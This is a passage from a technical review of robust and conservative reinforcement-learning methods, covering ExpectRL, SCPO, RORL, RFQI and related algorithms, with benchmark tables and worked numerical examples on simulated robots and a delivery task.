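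At each setting, the researchers average the return over 30 episodes. The benchmark's average score is the mean of these averages, and its worst-case score is the lowest of them. The return can be lower than the worst-case score in a single episode or at a setting between two grid points.

Training only in the nominal simulator, ExpectRL had a higher worst-case score than TD3 on all 15 tasks and a higher average on 13. The biggest improvement was on Walker with varied friction, where the worst case rose from 680 to 2,770 and the average from 3,120 to 3,660. On nine of the 15 tasks, however, the gain in the worst case is smaller than the two methods' reported spreads added together. ExpectRL also had the advantage of tuning, since Clavier and colleagues report the best of several levels for each task. (AutoExpectRL, which picks the level during training, scored similarly on most tasks.)

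Lower levels also tended to give better worst-case scores, and higher levels better average scores. In a repeat of the experiment with randomised simulators, the best level for the worst case was below the best level for the average on seven of the 15 tasks. The worst-case and average scores reported for a task may therefore come from different agents.

ExpectRL's gains on these MuJoCo tasks must come from variation in the critic's targets during training, because the tasks are deterministic apart from a random starting position, and an exact expectile backup would therefore change nothing. Some of this variation is error in the critic's own estimates, which would explain why ExpectRL also does better when the test environment matches the training one. TD3 also adds random noise to the next action. A low expectile over that noise penalises states in which a slightly different action would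 be much worse, and this could help when the robot's mass changes. Clavier and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

### What randomisation adds

Domain randomisation trains the agent across many simulators with different physical parameters, drawn in this benchmark from the same range as the test parameters. M2TD3, which Tanabe and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, also trains across this range but concentrates on parameters where the current policy performs poorly. It had already beaten two older adversarial methods, M3DDPG and RARL, on worst-case scores.

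Combining the expectile with randomisation makes it possible to separate their effects. The table gives worst-case scores in thousands, or in hundreds of thousands for HumanoidStandup, where a robot has to get up off the floor.

| Robot | Parameters varied | TD3 | ExpectRL | Randomisation | Randomisation + ExpectRL | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 2.22 | 2.65 | 3.51 | 3.36 | 3.84 |
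| Ant | 2 | 1.59 | 2.49 | 1.64 | 2.72 | 4.13 |
| Ant | 3 | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.32 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | −0.34 | −0.27 | 3.19 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | −0.53 | −0.22 | 2.12 | 1.77 | 2.61 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | −0.61 | −0.56 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Hopper | 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Hopper | 2 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hopper | 3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
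| Walker | 1 | 0.68 | 2.77 | 2.19 | 3.41 | 2.83 |
| Walker | 2 | 0.28 | 1.36 | 2.31 | 2.74 | 3.14 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| HumanoidStandup | 1 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| HumanoidStandup | 2 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| HumanoidStandup | 3 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Adding randomisation to ExpectRL raised the worst case on every task. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, where ExpectRL alone scored below zero in the worst setting and randomisation added between about 1,600 and 3,100. Adding the expectile to randomisation raised the worst case on ten tasks and lowered it on five. Four of the gains, but none of the losses, were larger than the combined spreads.

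Despite its place in the table, the expectile alone had a higher worst-case score than randomisation on six tasks, including all three HumanoidStandup tasks, although it was trained in only one simulator.

The expectile raised the randomised agents' average score on eight tasks and lowered it on seven, including every Ant and HalfCheetah task. On HalfCheetah with three varied parameters, the average fell from 5,540 to 4,520 and the worst case did not improve.

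Randomisation also lets the expectile give extra weight to the simulators in which an action turns out badly. Suppose that every simulator is deterministic, and that the risky action from the running example yields 10 in nine simulators out of ten and −20 in the tenth. Within any one simulator the action has a single outcome, so the expectile changes nothing. If the critic trains on data from all ten, with no input that identifies the simulator, its targets include both outcomes, and at level 0.3 it values the action at 3.82 instead of the mean, 7.

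The combined method had a higher worst-case score than M2TD3 on nine tasks and a lower one on six. The difference was larger than the combined spreads in only one of the nine wins (Walker with varied friction) and two of the six losses, so Clavier and colleagues' word "competitive" is fair for the worst case. The combined method had a higher average score than M2TD3 on 14 of the 15 tasks, though often only slightly. It also has fewer settings to tune.

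These comparisons measure something different from the test of ExpectRL alone, because M2TD3 and the randomised agents trained on the same range of masses and frictions that the benchmark then tested. That training required a simulator with adjustable parameters and a designer who knew which ones to adjust. Only TD3 and plain ExpectRL were tested on altered robots they had not encountered in training.

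### The worst value near the next state

Kuang and colleagues wanted an agent that trains in one simulator and is still prepared for next states it has never seen there. They start from the observation that any change in the dynamics affects the agent by changing which state comes next. Their method, state-conservative policy optimisation or SCPO, lets the simulator produce a next state s̃ as usual and then uses the worst value in a small neighbourhood around it:

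Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ Σ_s̃ P(s̃|s,a) [ min of V(s′) over all s′ within ε of s̃ ]

Here V(s′) is the average action-value in s′ under the current policy, and "within ε" means that no coordinate of the state differs by more than ε. When ε = 0, this is the ordinary backup. The policy also trains on the worst value near each state. In an ablation, the changes to the critic and to the policy both contributed.

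Searching the neighbourhood at every update would be slow, so they use an approximation. If ε is small, V is close to a straight line in each coordinate. The worst point is then a corner of the neighbourhood, where every coordinate has moved by ε in the direction that lowers V. A coordinate in which V has slope g contributes a loss of ε|g|, so the minimum is roughly

V(s̃) − ε × (sum of the absolute slopes of V at s̃)

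This is a gradient penalty, which a neural network library can compute without a search. It added about 32 per cent to the training time on the four tasks tested.

Suppose one action leads to a state with value 10, where the value has a slope of 300, as it might beside a ledge. Another action leads to a state with value 9, where the slope is 20. If the state has a single coordinate and ε = 0.005, the first state counts as 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and the second as 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, so the agent takes the second action. It would take the first if ε were below 1/280, or about 0.0036.

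This penalty does not need random outcomes, so unlike the expectile, it has an effect in a deterministic simulator. SCPO's adversary can only move the agent to nearby states, so the penalty is large where a small displacement greatly lowers the value and close to zero elsewhere. Under contamination, the adversary can send the agent to the same worst state from anywhere, so the penalty cancels out.

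The restriction to nearby states also limits the protection. If transitions are deterministic, SCPO is equivalent to a robust MDP whose uncertainty set uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability moves and how far. Kuang and colleagues note that this equivalence can fail when transitions are random, because a small Wasserstein change can include a small probability of landing far away. In the running example, if the outcomes worth 10 and −20 are distant states with flat values around them, SCPO leaves the risky action's value at 7 and doesn't guard against the bad outcome becoming more common. The gradient approximation can also miss a nearby drop. If the value is flat up to an edge and then falls sharply, the slope just before the edge is zero, so there is no penalty.

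To test SCPO, Kuang and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic. They chose ε = 0.005 by a search on Hopper and used it unchanged on Walker, HalfCheetah and a double pendulum. They also rescaled each coordinate of the state to a standard deviation of 1, which makes ε half a per cent of a standard deviation. They trained agents with five random seeds per task and tested each changed mass or friction over 160 episodes.

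SCPO made soft actor-critic more robust to changes in mass and friction, and its average returns were higher than those of the takeover adversary on most tasks. In the unchanged simulator, it performed almost the same as ordinary soft actor-critic. SCPO needed a small ε, because values of 0.01 or more could produce poor policies. Kuang and colleagues suggest starting with a penalty of about 0.5 per cent of the original objective.

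SCPO was also tested with masses and frictions drawn from bell-shaped distributions around the nominal values, on the grounds that small changes are more common in practice than large ones. In Hopper the standard deviation was 20 per cent for mass and 10 per cent for friction, cut off at three standard deviations. SCPO's returns were more concentrated at high values than those of ordinary soft actor-critic, except on the double pendulum, where the two agents did about equally well. That task becomes difficult only after extreme changes, which these distributions rarely produce. The results are averages and distributions of returns, so they cannot be compared directly with the worst-case scores for ExpectRL.

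### A shift in demand

Outside robotics, a common worry is that customers will behave differently from those in the training data. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, studied this with a small delivery problem. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid for 200 steps. Items appear at random and vanish after ten steps if the agent has not collected them. Each move reduces the reward by 1 and each delivery adds 15. The agent trains with one spatial pattern of items and is then tested on that pattern and eleven others.

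Their agent uses the exponential risk measure, which is hard to learn from single samples. They first trained a critic on the exponentials themselves, but training was unstable and risk-averse agents learned never to move. The final version applies the risk measure's formula to the one next state the agent observed and averages only over the actions it might take there. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased but report that it works well in practice.

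Unlike the full formula, the shortcut penalises only the agent's own random choices, not chance events such as where items appear. Suppose the agent's policy in the next state would pick an action worth 10 with probability 0.9 and one worth −20 with probability 0.1. At λ = 0.05 and without discounting, both formulas give a target of 4.02. But if the environment leads to states worth 10 or −20 with those same probabilities, each shortcut target is just the value of the state that occurred, and a squared-error loss averages them to 7. Even the penalty on random choices fades as the policy settles on one action per state, which training favours once the entropy bonus ends, 800,000 steps into the two-million-step run. Any lasting benefit probably comes from the earlier part of training.

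Enders and colleagues score each agent on a scale where 0 is the performance of a simple rule of heading for the most profitable item within reach, and 100 is that of an ordinary soft actor-critic agent trained on the shifted pattern. The table gives the results on the shifted patterns.

| Training method | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary soft actor-critic | 20% |
| Risk-averse soft actor-critic | up to 53% |
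| Permanent entropy bonus | about 60% |
| At least 40% of item locations redrawn uniformly | about 60–80% |

The risk-averse agent more than doubled the ordinary agent's score, but keeping the entropy bonus throughout training did slightly better. Combining the two brought no further improvement, and neither did a stronger penalty on large network weights, a standard remedy for overfitting. The best method was to redraw some item locations at random during training, a form of domain randomisation. As with the robots, training under varied conditions helped more than a conservative backup.

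Risk aversion also improved performance on the original pattern, whereas the entropy bonus reduced it. Enders and colleagues calculate that risk aversion is the better choice if performance on the original pattern has a weight of at least 37 per cent. Given the scores of 53 and 60, this implies that the risk-averse agent led by about 12 points on the original pattern.

The evidence here is more limited than for the robots. Most methods were trained with three seeds, and only the seed with the highest validation reward was tested, so the scores reflect good runs rather than typical ones. The choice of seed matters because strongly risk-averse agents converged on only some seeds. The scores are also averaged over the eleven shifted patterns, which can hide a poor result on one of them.

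### Changes that nobody simulated

These experiments date from 2019 to 2024. A designer could also combine an adversary with an ensemble of critics, lowering the values where the critics disagree. That disagreement shrinks as data accumulate, so any lasting protection against a shift would probably come from the adversary.

An adversary or a randomised simulator covers only the disturbances that the designer thought to include. Kuang and colleagues trained one soft actor-critic agent with randomised mass and another with randomised friction. Each agent handled changes in the parameter that had varied in its training but did poorly when the other parameter changed. SCPO coped with changes in both, although neither had varied in its training. This is the best evidence in these studies that a conservative value can help against a change the designer did not anticipate.

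This evidence still concerns mass and friction. Kuang and colleagues name wear and aerodynamic effects as disturbances that may be impossible to model in a simulator, in which case simulated tests cannot include them. The MuJoCo and delivery experiments described here also did not change the rewards or what the agent observed.

Even within a simulator, the worst case depends on what the researchers vary. ExpectRL's worst score on Walker was 2,770 when only the friction changed, 1,360 when the torso mass also changed, and 650 when the thigh mass changed too, although the agents in the last two tests had trained for longer.

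## Simulation tests of agents trained on fixed data

Experiments with offline agents separately test whether conservatism brings robustness. In the interactive experiments, researchers lowered action-values partly to help agents cope with changes. Most offline methods are conservative only because of missing data, so any tolerance of a changed environment would be a by-product. The theory gives little reason to expect such tolerance, because offline conservatism can fail to protect against changes in the recorded transitions, but neural networks may not behave like the tables in the proofs.

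### Benchmarks without a shift

Researchers usually compare offline methods on D4RL, a public collection of datasets mostly from simulated robots. An expert dataset comes from a fully trained policy, a medium dataset from a partly trained one, and a medium-replay dataset from all the experience an agent collected while training to the medium level. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

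*RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists results for 15 of these datasets. CQL, which penalises actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the data, averaged 70, while plain imitation of the recorded actions averaged 50. Most of CQL's advantage came from mixed data. It averaged 69 on the three medium-replay datasets, compared with 25 for imitation, but on the three expert datasets it averaged 104, compared with 103. CQL was a clear advance when it appeared in 2020, but later methods overtook it. EDAC, which trains a group of deliberately diverse critics, averaged 83.

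These scores do not measure robustness to a shift, because D4RL tests each agent in the simulator that produced its data. In the running example, an agent that always takes the risky action would get the highest possible score on such a benchmark, even though that action is worse after the change.

### Motors that deliver the wrong torque

*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant robots whose motors were made faulty after training. Throughout an episode, each motor delivered a fixed multiple of the torque the agent commanded. The multiples ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and from 0.5 to 1.5 on Ant. Some tests used random multiples. Others used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combined harmful sets of multiples and kept new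 sets that lowered the agent's return further.

The study covers three offline methods. BCQ learns to generate actions like those in the data and makes only small adjustments to them. TD3+BC adds a penalty on the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of the best recorded actions without evaluating any others. These methods constrain the policy or the backup instead of using CQL's penalty, so the results are only indirect evidence about CQL. The online agents used TD3, soft actor-critic and PPO, which has no action-value critic.

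The table gives the average return of each group of three methods. The online agents did not use a dataset.

| Robot | Training | No fault | Random faults | Worst faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Offline, medium data | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
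| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Offline, medium data | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline agents are more vulnerable than online ones. With expert data, the worst faults clearly hurt the offline agents more on two of the robots. On HalfCheetah, the offline agents lost 94 per cent of their return and the online agents 42 per cent, and on Ant the offline agents' return fell below zero. On Hopper, however, both groups lost about 85 per cent. Under random faults, the offline agents lost only 3 to 12 percentage points more of their original return than the online agents did.

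Offline agents trained on the medium data had a higher return than the online agents under the worst faults on Hopper and Ant. On HalfCheetah their return was lower, but they lost about the same share of it as the online agents, 41 per cent. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from the narrowness of the expert data. An expert rarely stumbles, so its records contain few examples of recovering from a bad position, whereas a partly trained policy visits a wider range of states.

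Coverage may not be the whole explanation, because the agents that learned from medium data also moved more slowly. An expert HalfCheetah may run too fast to tolerate a weak motor. On Hopper, Ayabe and colleagues used a clustering analysis and found the expert and medium datasets about equally diverse, yet the medium data raised the return under the worst faults from 376 to 649. Comparing agents whose returns are similar in the unchanged simulator would help separate the effects of coverage and speed.

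The study also does not compare conservative agents with non-conservative ones, since TD3 and soft actor-critic already use the smaller of two critics' values. PPO does not, and under the worst faults it was the best of the online methods on HalfCheetah and Ant but the worst on Hopper. The closest match is between TD3 and its offline counterpart, TD3+BC, which adds an imitation penalty and learns from a different source of data. Under the worst faults on Ant, TD3+BC scored much lower than TD3 when trained on expert data (−1,209 against 685) and much higher when trained on medium data (1,206). Ayabe and colleagues do not state how many agents of each kind they trained, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

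### Practising with the fault

An agent can compensate for a weak motor by commanding more torque. If the right torque in some state is 0.6 and the motor delivers 70 per cent of each command, the agent should command about 0.86. But if the data came from an expert with healthy motors, the recorded commands in that state will be near 0.6. A policy constraint discourages the agent from moving away from those commands, and nothing in the data indicates that it should.

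Ayabe and colleagues tried to add this information by multiplying the actions in the expert data by the faults. They did not rerun the simulator, so each record kept its original reward and next state. With a multiple of 0.7, the recorded command of 0.6 becomes 0.42. An agent that imitates it will command 0.42, and a motor with the same fault will deliver only 0.29, so the altered data teach the agent to adjust in the wrong direction. On Hopper, training on data with the worst faults reduced the average return from 2,533 to 454 even when the motors worked properly. Random multiples changed the Hopper results much less, as one would expect, because increases and decreases largely cancel out.

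In a later study, *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) first trained a TD3+BC agent on expert data. They then removed the imitation penalty and continued training with ordinary TD3 in the simulator for a million steps, so that the agents experienced the consequences of their actions. Some agents practised without faults, some with random faults and some with the worst faults that a search had found for the original policy. Faults occurred in half of the episodes on Hopper and a tenth on the other two robots.

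The table gives scores under newly generated worst-case faults, on the D4RL scale and averaged over five training runs.

| Robot | Offline only | Practice without faults | Practice with random faults | Practice with worst faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Practice with the worst faults gave the highest score on every robot. It reduced Hopper's score without faults from 111 to 84 and HalfCheetah's from 97 to 90, but raised Ant's from 120 to 130. Practice without faults also helped, providing about two-thirds of the total improvement on HalfCheetah and nearly half on Ant. The offline agents were therefore held back in large part by a lack of ordinary experience of their own actions.

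Ayabe and colleagues argue that offline conservatism and robustness to faulty actions are incompatible, but their formal result is more modest. It shows that if compensating for a fault requires actions further from the data than the constraint allows, a method that enforces the constraint cannot in general be expected to learn those actions from the data alone. The result does not establish how often compensation requires such actions.

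In a test of the constraint itself, keeping the imitation penalty while the agent practised with faults slowed its improvement and slightly lowered its final performance. If the constraint were the main obstacle, keeping it should have prevented most of the improvement, so the result suggests that the lack of relevant experience matters more. Removing the constraint without adding data would therefore probably not make an offline agent robust.

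Practice did not protect as well against other kinds of fault. A separate test used a second type of attack, which changed the motor multiples at every step. After three million steps of practice with fixed faults, Hopper's score under this attack had risen from 12 to 73, but Ant's had fallen from 72 to 50.

### Errors in what the agent observes

A faulty sensor gives the policy the wrong state without changing the robot's dynamics. Yang and colleagues argue that conservatism can make offline agents more sensitive to such errors, because a critic trained on limited data may assign very different values to neighbouring states.

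CQL's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that the risky action has a mean of 7 and the safe action a mean of 5 in two neighbouring states, and that the current policy always takes the risky one. The data contain the risky action 20 per cent of the time in the first state and 80 per cent in the second. With a penalty weight of c = 1, one CQL update gives the following values:

- first state: 7 − 4 = 3 for the risky action and 5 + 1 = 6 for the safe one
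- second state: 7 − 0.25 = 6.75 for the risky action and 5 + 1 = 6 for the safe one

The agent now prefers different actions in the two states, although the true values are the same in both. A small sensor error that makes one state look like the other would change its choice.

Yang and colleagues tested a CQL agent trained on the medium dataset for Walker. They altered the sensor readings within a small range, choosing the alteration that changed the policy's actions most. Even very small alterations significantly reduced performance. Adding a training loss that keeps values similar in neighbouring states made the agent more robust, especially to larger alterations. This is good evidence that CQL's critic was too uneven, but the experiment did not vary the strength of the conservative penalty, so it does not show that the penalty caused the unevenness.

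Their own method, RORL, combines smoothing with more conservatism. It starts from SAC-N, which uses the minimum of several critics, here ten, and adds three terms to the training losses:

- A value-smoothing term penalises each critic for changing its estimate when the state changes slightly. An increase has a weight of 0.8 and a decrease only 0.2, because overestimation is the greater danger offline.
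- A policy-smoothing term penalises the policy for choosing different actions in neighbouring states.
- A value penalty lowers the values of the policy's actions in states near the data, in proportion to the standard deviation of the critics' estimates.

The value penalty counteracts the overestimation that smoothing can cause. If the data contain a path with a value of 10 and the unrecorded state beside it is the edge of a cliff, smoothing raises that state's estimated value towards 10. The penalty lowers it again if the critics' estimates of it differ.

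The tests of RORL used the medium datasets for three robots and added errors of up to 0.3 standard deviations to each sensor reading. One test used random noise. In the other four, an attacker used either a quick or a thorough search to find the readings that most changed the policy's actions or that led to the actions the critics rated worst. Averaged over the five tests and all error sizes, RORL scored 71 on Walker, 61 on Hopper and 44 on HalfCheetah. EDAC, also with ten critics, scored 60, 50 and 40. RORL did not consistently beat EDAC under random noise, where RORL scored 94 on Walker and EDAC scored 95. A plain SAC-N agent with ten critics scored about 1 on Hopper, but it had failed to learn the task even without errors, so its score is not evidence about robustness.

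Yang and colleagues also tested RORL on Walker with its components removed one at a time. The strongest attack in their table of results is a thorough search for the readings that lead to the worst-rated actions.

| Version of RORL | Random noise | Strongest attack | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.1 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| Without value smoothing | 92.7 | 40.2 | 68.7 |
| Without policy smoothing | 92.8 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
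| Value penalty only at recorded states | 74.1 | 26.9 | 52.4 |
| Without the value penalty | 68.4 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

The value penalty was the most important part. Some of its benefit came from better learning, because the version without it also did much worse under random noise, which hardly affected the complete version. But the penalty also seems to add robustness. Averaged over the four attacks, the complete version scored 70 per cent of what it scored under random noise, compared with 58 per cent for the version without the penalty.

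Penalising the policy's actions only at the recorded states gave an average of 52, while extending the penalty to neighbouring states raised it to 71. This supports the view that ordinary offline conservatism gives little protection against sensor errors because it penalises actions only at recorded states. An agent with a faulty sensor acts on states slightly different from those in its data, so its values there need to be reliable too.

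Smoothing alone was less successful. Adding it to EDAC helped slightly against the largest errors but significantly reduced overall performance under attack. Adding it to IQL helped slightly on Walker and Hopper and had little effect on HalfCheetah. MICRO, a 2024 method cited in the first study by Ayabe and colleagues, also addresses altered states. It uses a conservative Bellman backup and several learned models of the environment.

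### Offline learning without explicit conservatism

Ni and colleagues provide the strongest experimental case against explicit conservatism. In their slot-machine example, a conservative agent missed a better machine because its data did not cover that machine. The alternative in that example was to maximise the average return over the plausible models, and their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this approach to robots. The agent has a memory, so during use it can work out which of its learned models fits best and adapt its behaviour.

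Without a penalty on unrecorded actions, the critic may overestimate them again. NEUBAY controls this by imagining long sequences of steps in its models. If it imagines H steps and then relies on the critic, the target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q(state and action after H steps)

After H imagined steps, the critic's error is multiplied by γ^H in the target. If the critic's estimate is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the target is about 95 too high after five steps, 53 after 64 and 0.6 after 512. But small errors in the models accumulate over many steps, so NEUBAY ends a sequence when the models disagree too much.

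NEUBAY often planned 64 to 512 steps ahead, and versions limited to short sequences failed because they severely overestimated the values. Ni and colleagues report that it performed about as well as the leading conservative methods on 33 datasets from the D4RL and NeoRL benchmarks, and set new records on seven of them. It did best on low-quality datasets and on medium-quality ones with moderate coverage. The best actions are likely to be rare or missing in such datasets, so staying close to the data limits an agent most there.

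NEUBAY's approach is less attractive when the data already contain good actions, because exploring then has a downside and little benefit. In the slot-machine example, trying a worse machine loses only a few payouts, but a robot or a medical device might do serious damage by trying a bad action that isn't in the data.

These results show that an offline agent can do well without explicit conservatism when data are missing, but they do not test a change after training. NEUBAY can adapt only to possibilities that its models include. For instance, suppose that an agent in the running example assumes that the bad outcome has a fixed probability and initially treats all values of that probability as equally likely. After ten tries with one bad outcome, its average estimate is one in six, at which the risky and safe actions are worth the same. Trying the risky action again loses nothing on average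 and provides information, so this agent would adapt quickly.

After a million tries of the risky action with 100,000 bad outcomes, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome is almost exactly 0.1. If the true chance then rises to 0.25, the agent would need about 800,000 more tries before its estimate reached one in six, because it treats the old records as evidence about the new environment. A conservative agent whose penalty shrinks as data accumulate would make the same mistake. To adapt sooner, the Bayesian agent would have to allow for the possibility that the environment has changed.

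### Settings chosen without a shift

Another defence of conservative methods is that researchers usually tune these methods for a high return in the unchanged simulator, and the best settings for a changed one may be different. The tests with faulty motors do not rule this out, because Ayabe and colleagues trained the offline agents with a software library's default settings. They varied the dataset and the size of the faults, but not the strength of the constraints. A stronger constraint would have made the agents imitate the data more closely, so its effect would probably have depended on how well the recorded behaviour tolerated the faults.

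Yang and colleagues adjusted RORL for the attack experiments. For Walker, they smoothed the policy over a neighbourhood of 0.01 in the ordinary benchmark and 0.07 in the attack experiments. They left EDAC at its usual setting, which may have given RORL an advantage. They also compared the methods on six datasets, using RORL's benchmark settings and errors of up to 0.05. EDAC and SAC-N still lost performance faster than RORL on most tasks and attacks, so the adjustment is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

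The attacks may have favoured EDAC. Two of them used the agent's own critics to find harmful readings, and an uneven critic can mislead the attacker as well as the agent. When both agents faced attacks based on the same critics, RORL's lead on Walker under the largest errors grew from 37 to 51 points.

One RORL experiment comes close to testing different levels of conservatism under a shift. Yang and colleagues trained versions with six, eight and ten critics on Walker. All three performed similarly without sensor errors, but the version with ten critics did considerably better as the errors grew. Taking the minimum of ten critics is more conservative than taking the minimum of six, and the larger group also gives a better measure of where the critics disagree, which improves the value penalty near the data. The experiment does not separate these effects, but it shows that settings with nearly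 equal nominal returns can differ considerably in robustness.

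## Direct comparisons with robust MDP algorithms

A robust MDP algorithm can learn from the same kind of fixed dataset as a conservative offline method, once the designer has chosen an uncertainty set around the environment that produced the data. The two families are hard to compare fairly because published algorithms usually differ in much more than how they lower their value estimates.

### Learning a worst case from nominal data

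Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) developed robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*. All of RFQI's data come from the nominal environment, so it has to calculate a worst case over environments from which it has no data.

RFQI uses a total-variation set, in which the adversary may move up to a share ε of the probability from some next states to others. Panaganti and colleagues also assume a fail state that is worth zero and that the agent can never leave, such as when a robot has collapsed and cannot get up. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state is worth less than the fail state. The most harmful attack therefore moves probability from the best next states to the fail state. Suppose four next states are equally likely and have values of 2, 4, 6 and 8. With ε = 0.25, the adversary moves all the probability of the state worth 8 to the fail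 state, and the average value falls from 5 to 3.

An agent can calculate this number without knowing the probabilities. Let V(s′) be the value of the best action in the next state, and let u be a cap on that value. The worst case equals

max over u of ( E[ min(V(s′), u) ] − εu )

where the average uses only the nominal environment. No choice of u can give a number above the true worst case. Capping the values never raises them, and once they all lie between 0 and u, moving a share ε of the probability lowers their average by at most εu. In the example, a cap of 5 gives 4 − 1.25 = 2.75 and a cap of 6 gives 4.5 − 1.5 = 3, which is exactly the worst case. The best cap is the value that a share ε of the next states exceed.

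This is the dual form of the robust backup. It replaces a search over transition models with a search over one number for each state and action. Even that would be slow in a large problem, so RFQI trains a second network to output the cap u(s,a). Each round has two steps:

- The cap network trains on the records to make the average of min(V(s′), u) − εu as large as possible.
- The critic trains with the usual squared error towards the target r + γ [ min(V(s′), u(s,a)) − εu(s,a) ].

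Once the cap is fixed, each recorded transition gives an unbiased sample of the average target. This is not true of the exponential backup, because it takes the logarithm of an average.

RFQI's adversary can send the agent to the fail state from any state, even after an action that never fails in the data. An agent in the running example therefore switches to the safe action only when ε is above 0.4, as with the earlier total-variation set that allowed any next state.

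### How RFQI performed

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on CartPole and Hopper, averaging the results over 20 training runs. On CartPole they changed the strength of the push on the cart and disturbed the agent's actions, and on Hopper they changed the stiffness of the leg joint. RFQI kept more of its reward than ordinary fitted Q-iteration, which is essentially the same algorithm without the worst-case target. It also did better than DQN on CartPole and TD3 on Hopper.

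The other competitors were soft-robust agents, which train online on data from several models in the uncertainty set. RFQI had data from only one model, but it matched the soft-robust agent on CartPole and beat the one on Hopper.

The comparison with ordinary fitted Q-iteration is good evidence that the worst-case target helps. But these tests did not include CQL or another leading conservative offline method, so they cannot show whether a stated uncertainty set works better than a penalty for missing data.

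Panaganti and colleagues also prove that RFQI's policy comes close to the best possible worst case. The part of their error bound that depends on the number of records N is

16 / (ε(1−γ)³) × √(18·C·L / N)

C, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the data cover the states and actions that any policy might reach in the nominal environment. L grows logarithmically with the number of functions the two networks can represent. The proof also assumes the fail state and networks flexible enough to represent the backups and caps.

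The bound shows which factors matter, but it is far too loose to use for deciding how much data to collect. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.3, it requires more than 10¹⁵ records, even with perfect coverage, to guarantee a return within 10 of the best when the maximum possible return is 100. The bound also grows as ε approaches zero because of how it is proved, even though the problem then becomes an ordinary MDP.

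### How many samples a robust guarantee needs

Sharper results exist for problems small enough that the action-values fit in a table. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025; revised October 2026) studies a robust form of Q-learning with a total-variation uncertainty set. The agent learns from a single nominal trajectory. When it observes a next state with a high value, the algorithm may replace that state with a fixed one before updating, which imitates the adversary's attack. It chooses which states to replace using values from an earlier stage of training.

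The algorithm stores one number per state-action pair, plus a small overhead. A method that estimates the transition model needs a number for every combination of state, action and next state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that method needs 10 million numbers, compared with about 10,000 for the algorithm.

To estimate every robust action-value to within an error d, Jiao and Li's algorithm needs at most about

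1 / ( μ d² (1−γ)³ max(1−γ, ε) ) + t / ( μ(1−γ) )

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here μ is the share of time that the trajectory spends on its least-visited state-action pair, and t is roughly how many steps the trajectory takes to forget where it started. The first term is within a factor of 1/(1−γ) of the best that any algorithm could achieve. Jiao and Li believe that Q-learning cannot avoid this factor.

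Solving the robust problem can take fewer samples than solving the ordinary one. The corresponding bound for standard Q-learning has (1−γ)⁴ where the robust bound has (1−γ)³ max(1−γ, ε). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, the robust algorithm's first term is 20 times smaller. A strong adversary makes states closer in value, because it can send the agent from any of them to the worst one. With rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary values can differ by up to 100 at this discount factor, but robust values by at most about 4.8. An error of 1 is therefore much more serious in the robust problem, so the saving in samples is smaller than the factor of 20 suggests.

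Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence behave differently. In the running example, raising the chance of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.25 takes a KL radius of about 0.092, but the agent already switches to the safe action at a radius of 0.021. This is because a KL adversary cannot give the safe action an outcome it has never had.

The dual form of the KL backup links it to the exponential backup. For a radius ε, the worst case is

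max over λ of ( −(1/λ) log E[ exp(−λV(s′)) ] − ε/λ )

The first part is the exponential value from earlier. A robust MDP with a KL set therefore uses an exponential backup but sets λ separately for each state and action. For the risky action at a radius of 0.092, λ is about 0.037. The exponential value at that λ is 5.02. Subtracting ε/λ, which is 2.52, gives 2.5, the action's value in the changed environment.

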